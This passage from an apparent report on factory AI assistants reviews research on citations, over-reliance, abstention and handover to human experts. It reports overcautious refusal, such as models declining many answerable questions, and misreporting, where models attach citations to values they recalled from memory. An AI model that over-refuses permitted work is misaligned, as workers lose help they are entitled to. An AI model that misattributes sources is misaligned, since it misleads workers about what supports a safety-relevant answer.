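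Experts rated the Equipment Assistant's answers 4.58 out of 5 on average, against 4.14 for the ordinary GPT-4o model, and the Composites Guide's answers 4.0 against 3.23. In two informal studies, one with five people and one with three, some participants liked having references to follow up. Neither the ratings nor the studies measured whether the references helped anyone catch a mistake.

When asked about a thermoformer button marked "MCF override", the Equipment Assistant wrongly replied that it temporarily bypasses the limits on mould-closing force. The button moves part of the machine, called the car, away from the forming station during setup. An operator who believed the answer would not expect anything to move, and the right page of the manual would have corrected that belief.

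The Composites Guide also sometimes left out the extra resources its instructions required. A factory should therefore use ordinary software to attach the source and the contact to every answer, instead of relying on the language model to include them.

### Does the cited passage support the answer?

Language models have become good at quoting but remain much worse at choosing quotes that support everything they write. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections from four medical guidelines and asked 222 questions. The models had to back every claim with a word-for-word quote. Another language model then judged whether the quotes fully supported each claim, and its judgments agreed well with those of two human judges.

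Most of the models attached a genuine quote to more than 90 percent of their claims. But the share of fully supported claims ranged from 13.2 percent for GPT-4.1 mini to 78.3 percent for GPT-5 mini. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98 percent of its claims but fully supported only 37.1 percent.

The usual fault was a detail in the claim that was missing from the quote. In one example, the model wrote that a patient should hear about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the quote gave the dose and no starting date. The missing evidence was often elsewhere in the material, and searching for it raised Claude Opus 5's figure to 85.1 percent, so most of these claims were not invented. But if more than half of the quotes are incomplete even when the answer is right, readers can't treat an incomplete quote as a warning. A technician who has seen many correct answers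 with incomplete quotes has little reason to question a pressure limit that is not in the manual.

These conditions were favourable because Zhang and colleagues wrote the questions from the guidelines. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that 50 to 90 percent of seven models' responses to open medical questions were not fully supported by the sources they cited.

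A citation can also point to a passage the model did not use. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this by replacing a fact in the retrieved passages, typically a date, with a false one and asking the question again. A model that still gave the original fact must have answered from memory. Six fairly small open models did so for 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the claims that could be classified. The rate depended on how far the false date was from the true one, and for two of the models it fell to 4.6 and 8.5 percent when the dates were close. The four larger models put a citation on 89 to 100 percent of the answers they gave from memory, about as often as on their other answers.

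The memorized fact was true in the experiment, but in a factory it could be wrong. For instance, if engineers have lowered the pressure limit on a modified pump and the model outputs the manufacturer's standard value it memorized, the worker would see that value with a reference to the document that contradicts it.

Software that judges whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at finding values that a model had remembered but attributed to a passage. A simple search of the cited passage for the value looks more promising. In the tests of one model, this search would have flagged all 35 remembered values. It would also have raised about 13 false alarms among 373 sound claims, since the cited passage contained the value in 96.5 percent of them. The experiment made the check easy by removing the original value from every passage, whereas a real manual may contain the same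 number in another context. Still, a factory could add such a check for pressures, temperatures and error codes with little effort.

### Does the worker open it?

Most people do not open sources, at least in online experiments. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), people asked a chatbot their own questions and checked the citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8 percent). In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people each received four answers with links to sources, and 189 of them never clicked a link.

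Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, but the students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 percent of the time. Their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. They used ChatGPT's references most, hovering over about 22 percent and clicking on about 12 percent. The difference between hovering and clicking matters in a factory because touchscreens have no mouse pointer.

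A better layout may do little to change this. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared four ways of presenting sources and found that people opened the full text less than once per round with each. It also suggests that hiding sources in a footer or a folded panel discourages people from forming the habit of checking, which is a reason not to put them at the bottom of the screen, where the Delft assistant shows them.

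None of these people were working on a machine, and a technician who could injure a hand may check more. Being observed also increases checking. Kim and colleagues recorded source clicks in 63.8 percent of cases when 16 people thought aloud in front of a researcher, compared with 25.8 percent in the online experiment. A supervised trial on the factory floor will probably overstate how often workers open the manual when they are unsupervised.

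### Does reading it stop them from following a wrong answer?

Sources seem to reduce over-reliance slightly. In the online experiment, Kim and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half of the AI answers were wrong. Some answers came with links, some with a paragraph of explanation, and some with both.

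| What people saw | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Showing sources alone led people to follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones, while an explanation made them more likely to follow the AI whether or not it was right. If 900 of 1,000 answers were right, adding an explanation to the sources would, at these rates, lead people to follow about 59 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones. That makes an explanation worth adding for questions about label glue but not for questions about lockout, where a mistake is more serious.

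When the AI's answer was wrong, 37.0 percent of people who opened a source gave the right answer, compared with 24.2 percent of those who had links but ignored them. This means 63 percent of those who opened a source still followed the wrong answer, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. The difference between the groups may not be due to reading the sources, because people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. People who opened a source also took about twice as long, 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08.

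People also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7 percent) than when it was consistent (83.3 percent). Only three of the explanations contained a contradiction, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. If the result holds, an assistant should show workers any conflict between the manual and an operator's report instead of hiding it in fluent prose.

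Showing more detail about sources does not necessarily help. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle et al., 2026) describes an interface that matches each claim in an answer to evidence and lists relevant claims that the answer left out. In the study, 26 NASA researchers edited AI-written drafts with this interface and with a simpler one that showed only the source text. Trust in the language model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but people kept as much of the AI's draft as before. The researchers also found the interface less usable. More than half mentioned lack of time, and one wrote that they depended on the AI more because of it. Experienced researchers with about 20 minutes per task became warier without changing what they did, so a technician at a stopped line may well do the same.

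### Why an unread source reassures people

A citation can raise trust even when it is irrelevant. Ding and colleagues took answers that ChatGPT had written without sources and added either relevant web search results or random links from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. The paper reports that even the random links raised trust, though less than the relevant ones.

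The researchers offer two explanations. A citation looks like someone else's endorsement, and being able to check may itself reassure people, just as a customer who is free to watch the mechanic feels less need to. On this view, people check when they already have doubts, which fits the finding that those who checked gave lower ratings.

Kim and colleagues found a similar effect on confidence. Adding sources to a bare wrong answer raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, even though they followed fewer of the wrong answers. Workers could therefore tell a factory that the source list makes them feel safer even if they have never opened it.

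### The step that retrieval missed

Workers who are shown the source passage can see when an answer disagrees with it, but they can't tell from the comparison that the passage is incomplete, like the one missing step 1 of the pump procedure. If the answer matches an incomplete passage, comparing the two makes the answer look more reliable than it is.

Retrieval can make a language model leave out a warning it would otherwise have given. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) tested whether models included the statements that a good medical answer must contain. When the search failed to find the supporting evidence, Llama-3.1-8B included 46.7 percent of these statements without retrieval and 39.4 percent with it. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, the share fell only from 58.1 to 56.4 percent. A model with no documents might have told the technician to release the pressure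 first, because that is common advice about pumps.

The list of omitted claims in *PaperTrail* is meant to address this kind of problem, but it can include only what the software finds in the documents it searches. A simpler remedy is to open the manual at the start of the procedure instead of at the matching passage. The technician would then see step 1 even without suspecting it was missing. If the lockout instruction is in a separate safety chapter, the factory would also need to link that chapter to every job that requires it.

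### Other ways to prompt a check

*Stated uncertainty*, the least demanding alternative, means that the assistant highlights doubtful parts of an answer or says that it is unsure. In the earlier studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed, some forms of this improved reliance and others did not. It is unlikely to help with a missing step, because if the model has copied four other steps correctly from a manual, the answer contains nothing doubtful to mark. It suits single facts better, since the assistant can say, for example, "This temperature is not in the manual."

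A *cognitive forcing function* makes people think before they can continue. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested such functions with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

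The abstract reports that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. The group that answered them had the lowest over-reliance, but the difference was statistically reliable only against the what-if group, not against the control group, which answered no questions. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group's odds of judging accurately were less than half the control group's. People considered the what-if questions more helpful, although the group that answered them over-relied the most, so perceived helpfulness is a poor guide to which questions work.

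An earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which Ghosh and colleagues summarise, had more favourable results. Making people consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people tended to find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

There is a good argument for asking workers for their own diagnosis before showing the answer, since they then have an independent view to compare with the assistant's. Ghosh and colleagues did not test this, but Siddique recommends the same order for hazard lists. It should work best for experienced technicians. A novice may have no diagnosis to give, and if the system adds a guess to the search, it could do harm by steering the answer toward that guess. A better question for novices might be "What could still move or spray when you open this?", which directs their attention to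 the compressed air even if they have no idea what caused the jam.

*Step-by-step confirmation* shows one step at a time and waits for the worker to report that it is done. No experiment appears to have tested this with a language model and a repair. Some Delft operators turned over maintenance cards without doing the task, so workers might also press a "Done" button without doing the step. Asking for a reading makes this less likely, because the worker has to look at the gauge to know what to enter. But an assistant that has left out the lockout step will not ask anyone to confirm it, so the confirmations should come from an approved checklist for the job, not from the generated answer.

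Training has the best evidence, although that evidence comes from students using older diagnostic aids. In experiments by Bahner, Manzey and their colleagues, students who had seen an aid make one kind of mistake got better at catching that kind, but not necessarily others. Training should therefore include the specific mistakes workers need to catch, such as a well-written procedure that omits the lockout step. A general warning that AI can be wrong is not enough. There is still little evidence on training for language models, but *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from these models when they also receive training in AI.

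### Gloves, noise and a stopped line

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. Factory conditions make almost every check harder. A gloved finger can miss a small reference number, and a worker cannot skim a passage that a voice assistant reads aloud, and may not hear it in a noisy hall. One of the NASA researchers found *PaperTrail* cluttered on a small laptop, and a phone screen is much smaller. Kernan Freire and colleagues cite a study of smartwatches that notified operators of machine errors. The study stressed the need for concise displays.

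Checking an answer adds time to the stoppage. In the earlier example with 10 percent wrong answers, checking saved time if it took less than two and a half minutes and caught every mistake. If opening a source catches only an extra 13 percent of wrong answers, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the check has to take less than about 20 seconds to save time. Opening a source took people about a minute longer, so the check would take more time than it saved, and the reason to insist on it is the risk of injury.

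Some measures fit these conditions much better than others. The figure of one minute to open a source comes from Kim and colleagues, and the other entries are judgements.

| Measure | Gloves, noise and small screen | Time during a stoppage |
|---|---|---|
| Machine label and short passage, shown without a tap | Good, if the type is large | Seconds |
| Link to the original page | Poor on a phone, better on a fixed screen | About a minute |
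| Warning of uncertainty | Good on a screen, easily missed as speech | Seconds |
| Worker's own diagnosis first | Poor if typed, unreliable if spoken in noise | Up to a minute |
| Entering a gauge reading | Good with large number keys | A walk to the gauge |
| Training on known mistakes | Needs no screen at the line | None |

For most questions, the label and a short passage are probably enough. For a job that involves hazardous energy, the safest display is the approved procedure itself, opened at step 1 on a screen large enough to read, with no summary above it. The assistant then acts as a search engine, and the worker no longer has to compare a summary with the procedure to find a missing step. The worker still has to check the label to confirm that the procedure is for the right machine.

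The assistant should also require workers to answer questions and enter gauge readings only on these jobs. If it did so before every answer about label glue, workers would soon tap through the prompts or stop asking it for help, and they would do the same on jobs where the check could keep someone from losing a hand.

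## Declining to answer and handing over to a person

The assistant should not answer some questions, however well it displays its sources. *Abstention* means the assistant declines because its evidence is too weak or the matter is too dangerous. *Escalation* means it passes the question to a person with the knowledge and authority to decide it. Abstention without escalation is of little use, because a worker who gets only a refusal still has a stopped machine.

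### Three reasons to decline

| Reason | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds no relevant passage | A fault that nobody has recorded | Similarity search nearly always finds something |
| Confidence in the answer is low | Two manuals give different pressures | The confidence estimate may be wrong |
| The matter is on a fixed list | Bypassing an interlock, mixing chemicals | Workers may word the question in a way the list misses |

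A similarity search returns nothing only if the designer sets a minimum score, and a passage about a slightly different pump can easily exceed that score. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of commercial systems, likewise points out that an attached source shows that the search returned something, but the source may not contain the answer.

Searching for exact words gives a clearer signal because it can return no results. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) tried five questions that the document did not answer. The system answered four of them with similarity search and none with a plain word search. Five questions prove little, but a larger test points the same way. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three collections. Replacing a hybrid search with one based on explicit word conditions raised refusals from 77 to 83 percent and cut invented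 answers from 13 to 8 percent. However, a word search also finds nothing when the worker and the manual use different names for the same part.

The fixed list is for matters that a person should decide even if the assistant has the right answer. ADMITBench applies this principle in its case D03, where an instruction fails because the assistant had no authority to give it. Ordinary software should enforce the list, so that enforcement doesn't depend on the language model's judgement. The software should check the worker's question and also check the drafted answer before showing it, because a question such as "How do I keep the line running with the door open?" mentions neither an interlock nor a bypass.

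The list should be short. A job with an approved lockout procedure does not have to be on it if the worker is authorized to do the job, because the assistant can open the procedure.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enough

The Delft prompt in *Knowledge sharing in manufacturing using LLM-powered tools* instructed the language model not to respond without relevant passages. The same model that may misread the passages therefore also has to determine whether they are good enough. If the instruction works, the worker gets no response and no indication of whom to call.

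In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, Sinha and McDonald (2026) gave 13 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a clearer instruction: copy the answer from a radiology report or mark the question as unanswerable. Doctors had written the 614 questions without seeing the text of the reports, much as a technician asks without knowing what the manual contains. The reports did not answer 154 of the questions, but the models answered 12 to 26 percent of these anyway. They also declined 6 to 20 percent of the questions that the reports did answer.

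Adding an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt made 12 of the 13 models decline more often, but it did not make them better at choosing when to decline. Together they declined 272 answerable questions that they had answered without the example, and about three quarters of those earlier answers had matched the correct text fairly well. They also gave 55 fewer false answers. That trade-off may be worthwhile for questions about caustic liquid, but hardly for questions about label glue.

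Models do much better when the documents are plainly irrelevant. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) gave three models five unrelated documents per question and checked whether they reported that the answer was missing. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) gave the same three models a harder test, in which the documents were related to the question but lacked the one fact needed to answer it.

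| Model | Declines with unrelated documents | Declines with related documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | over 99% | 78% |
| Gemma 4 31B | over 99% | 83% |
| GPT-5 nano | 94% | 59% |

The two tests differ in their questions and scoring, so the gap is only a rough measure. But a factory with many similar machines resembles the harder test.

Thakur and colleagues built their test from a wiki about the video game *Minecraft*. They gave 27 models the wiki as it stood in March 2025 and asked 300 questions about things that players could only have learned later. On average, the models declined to answer 17 percent of the time without documents and 56 percent with five retrieved passages. When the models could request up to two more rounds of searching, the figure fell to 46 percent, while accuracy on answerable questions barely rose. A factory assistant that runs extra searches to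 avoid missing a step may therefore also answer more questions that it should decline.

Some models denied that the item in the question existed. When asked about copper horse armour, which was new to the game, one model replied that there was no such item and that it would give no protection. In a factory, a technician might ask about a vent valve that engineers fitted last month, and the assistant might reply that the machine has none.

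Waiting for a better model may not solve the problem. Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size or release date and its ability to decline to answer, although their test left out the strongest current models. Sinha and McDonald did include Claude Opus 5 in theirs, and it answered 16 percent of the unanswerable questions.

More reasoning does not reliably help either. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that training models to reason made them decline 24 percent less often on average, and that a careful prompt helped but did not solve the problem. One of its examples is how much medicine to give a dog, when the question gives the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. "How long must I wait before opening the pump?" also lacks necessary information if nobody has read the pressure. In the tests by Thakur and colleagues, reasoning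 did harm mainly when the models had no documents, and its effect varied when they did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often register internally that a problem has no solution but answer anyway, which suggests that better training could fix part of the problem.

### How sure the assistant should be

Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs *W*, and passing the question to a person costs *E*, mainly in that person's time and a longer stoppage. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, answering costs (1 − p)·W on average. The assistant should answer only if this is less than E, which means:

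p > 1 − E/W

Let E be 50 euros. If a wrong answer spoils some labels and costs 200 euros, the assistant should answer when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. If a wrong answer damages a machine and costs 5,000 euros, the threshold is 99 percent. If a wrong answer costs less than asking someone, the assistant should always answer. The earlier time model is a special case in which E is the wait for a colleague and W is that wait plus the time spent on the wrong remedy.

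The rule assumes that the person who takes over is always right. If experts get 2 percent of the 5,000-euro questions wrong, the threshold falls from 99 to 97 percent. It falls much further if the person taking over is a tired colleague who is guessing.

A more serious problem is that the assistant can only estimate *p*. The rule works only if these estimates are *calibrated*, meaning that answers with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave the maximum confidence to more than 73 percent of their responses, although only 40 to 69 percent were right. A system that relied on such estimates would answer nearly every question. Even at 69 percent accuracy, answering would cost an average of 62 euros for the labels and 1,550 euros for the machine, while asking someone would cost 50 euros.

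A factory can check calibration with its own test questions by grouping the answers by stated confidence and counting how many in each group are right. It can also use agreement between models instead of a model's own confidence estimate. Sinha and McDonald kept an answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also chosen to answer, which cut false answers by 4 percentage points with no detectable loss in overall quality. The gain is modest given that the method requires running 13 models, and it can miss mistakes that the models share.

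The rule fails when a wrong answer could injure someone. If a crushed hand is valued at a million euros, the threshold is 99.995 percent, and a factory would need about 60,000 test answers with no dangerous errors to show that the assistant meets it. Nobody will run that test for each kind of question. The calculation is also open to a moral objection, because the company saves the 50 euros while the worker suffers the injury. The fixed list, which ignores confidence, is the better rule for such questions.

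### What fewer errors cost

Raising the threshold prevents errors, but it also makes the assistant refuse questions it could have answered. Muhamed and colleagues found that models which rarely answered when they should have refused tended to refuse too often. GPT-4o answered only 4 percent of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60 percent of the answerable ones. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction between documents but refused 26 percent of the questions it should have answered, compared with 6.5 percent for GPT-5.

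The results from Thakur and colleagues show what this could mean for a hypothetical factory where workers ask 1,000 questions, the documents answer 800 of them, and every refusal leads to a handover.

| Model | Unsupported responses | Answerable questions declined | All handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 134 | 3 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 53 | 32 | 179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 25 | 170 | 346 |
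| Trust-Align 3B, trained to decline | 21 | 451 | 630 |

Switching off Gemini's reasoning avoids 28 unsupported responses but adds 167 handovers, or about six for each response avoided. At 50 euros per handover, this saves money if an unsupported response costs more than about 300 euros. Switching from there to Trust-Align avoids only three or four more unsupported responses and adds nearly 90 handovers for each, which saves money only if an unsupported response costs more than roughly 4,400 euros. This calculation excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, but it shows why one setting cannot suit both errors involving label glue and errors that damage machines.

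The assistant can sometimes avoid the choice by asking the worker a question. Asking "Which pump?" takes seconds, and the reply may make the original question answerable. But the assistant has to recognise why it cannot answer, and models are poor at this. When Muhamed and colleagues required models to give the right reason for refusing, the best score was 73 percent with one document and 47 percent with several. The models often mistook ambiguous questions for missing information. In a factory, that mistake would send a technician across the hall when scanning the code on the pump would have been enough.

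### A good handover

Kernan Freire and colleagues describe the Delft factories' existing procedure for faults that operators could not solve. The operators at the line tried first. If they failed, they used company phones to call an expert operator from another line, the shift lead or technical services. The assistant could be a new first step in this procedure.

This works well for a foaming filler, but a dangerous question should skip some steps. An expert colleague may know how the night crew bypasses a guard but have no authority to allow it. The factory should therefore decide in advance who receives each matter on the fixed list, and name a role that somebody fills on every shift rather than a person who may be on holiday. If nobody replies within a few minutes, the system should call the next person.

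The assistant should also pass on enough for the expert to start work. The Composites Guide that Kapoor and colleagues built gives users the contact details of experts, but the user then has to explain the problem from the beginning. For the jammed filling machine, a useful message might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Machine and place | Filling machine, line 2 |
| Question in the worker's own words | "Canister stuck under the head, how do I get it out?" |
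| State of the machine | Stopped, guard door shut, air pressure still on |
| What the worker has done | Pressed the stop button |
| Why the assistant declined | Worker has no lockout training |
| Documents found | Approved procedure for clearing jams |

The message leaves out the assistant's own guess at a remedy, which the expert should see only after forming a view.

Meanwhile the worker should stop, make the machine safe and wait. An untrained operator told to "make safe" might try to isolate the machine. For this operator, it means leaving the guard door shut and keeping other people away. Other machines need different instructions, and stopping a chemical process halfway may make it more dangerous. Engineers should write these instructions for each machine beforehand, and the assistant should show them word for word with every refusal.

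After solving the problem, the expert can write down the details while both they and the worker still remember them. The solution should then go through the same approval as any other new entry. Someone other than the expert should approve it, since a fix that worked once may have depended on the product or on luck. The entry should record the conditions under which the fix worked, and the assistant should keep handing the question over to a person until the entry is approved.

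All of this is based on general principles, because there appears to be no field study of handovers from a factory assistant. The Delft researchers did not test a handover. *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing*, a review by Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim of research on language models in factories, found that most approaches do not adequately deal with human oversight or uncertainty. Nobody seems to have recorded how often workers wait for the expert, how long they wait, or what they do when nobody comes.

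### Where handovers break down

The most obvious objection is that there may be no expert at night. A longer wait lowers the threshold, as in the time model. If waiting costs 400 euros instead of 50, the threshold for a 5,000-euro mistake drops from 99 to 92 percent.

An on-call technician can help with only some problems by phone. The technician can talk an operator through dealing with a foaming filler, but cannot see whether a valve is shut and should not talk an untrained person through a lockout. In those cases, someone has to come in or the line has to stay stopped until morning. A factory that finds this too expensive already had a staffing problem before it bought an assistant.

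Experts may also get too many calls. In the earlier risk estimate, workers ask 200 questions a day, 10 of them about hazardous energy. If each handover takes an expert 15 minutes, those 10 take two and a half hours a day. Handing over a fifth of all questions would take 10 hours, and the experts would soon stop answering. Some of these calls would have come without the assistant, so the factory should count how many calls experts get before introducing it. If the number then rises, the factory should first relax the threshold for harmless questions, so that the assistant answers more of them, and leave the fixed list unchanged.

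An expert who is short of time may approve a draft without checking it, much as some Delft operators turned over maintenance cards without doing the task. It helps to ask the expert to give an instruction instead of clicking "Approve". A factory can also measure how often experts approve without checking by occasionally sending them a draft with a known error, such as a missing lockout step, provided the system can never pass that draft on to a worker.

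A worker who gets a refusal may ask an ordinary chatbot the same question on a private phone. Kernan Freire and colleagues found that some operators already used WhatsApp for work instead of official channels, and *Knowledge sharing in manufacturing using LLM-powered tools* cites earlier research in which operators preferred their own smartphones to official procedures. The chatbot will probably answer, since models rarely decline to answer when they have no documents, but even a web search won't find the factory's own instructions. The factory will also have no record of the advice.

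Workers are more likely to accept a refusal if it explains the danger in one sentence and includes a button that calls the right person, because they then have a faster way to get help than typing the question again. Banning private phones would be hard to enforce and would not get a stopped machine running.
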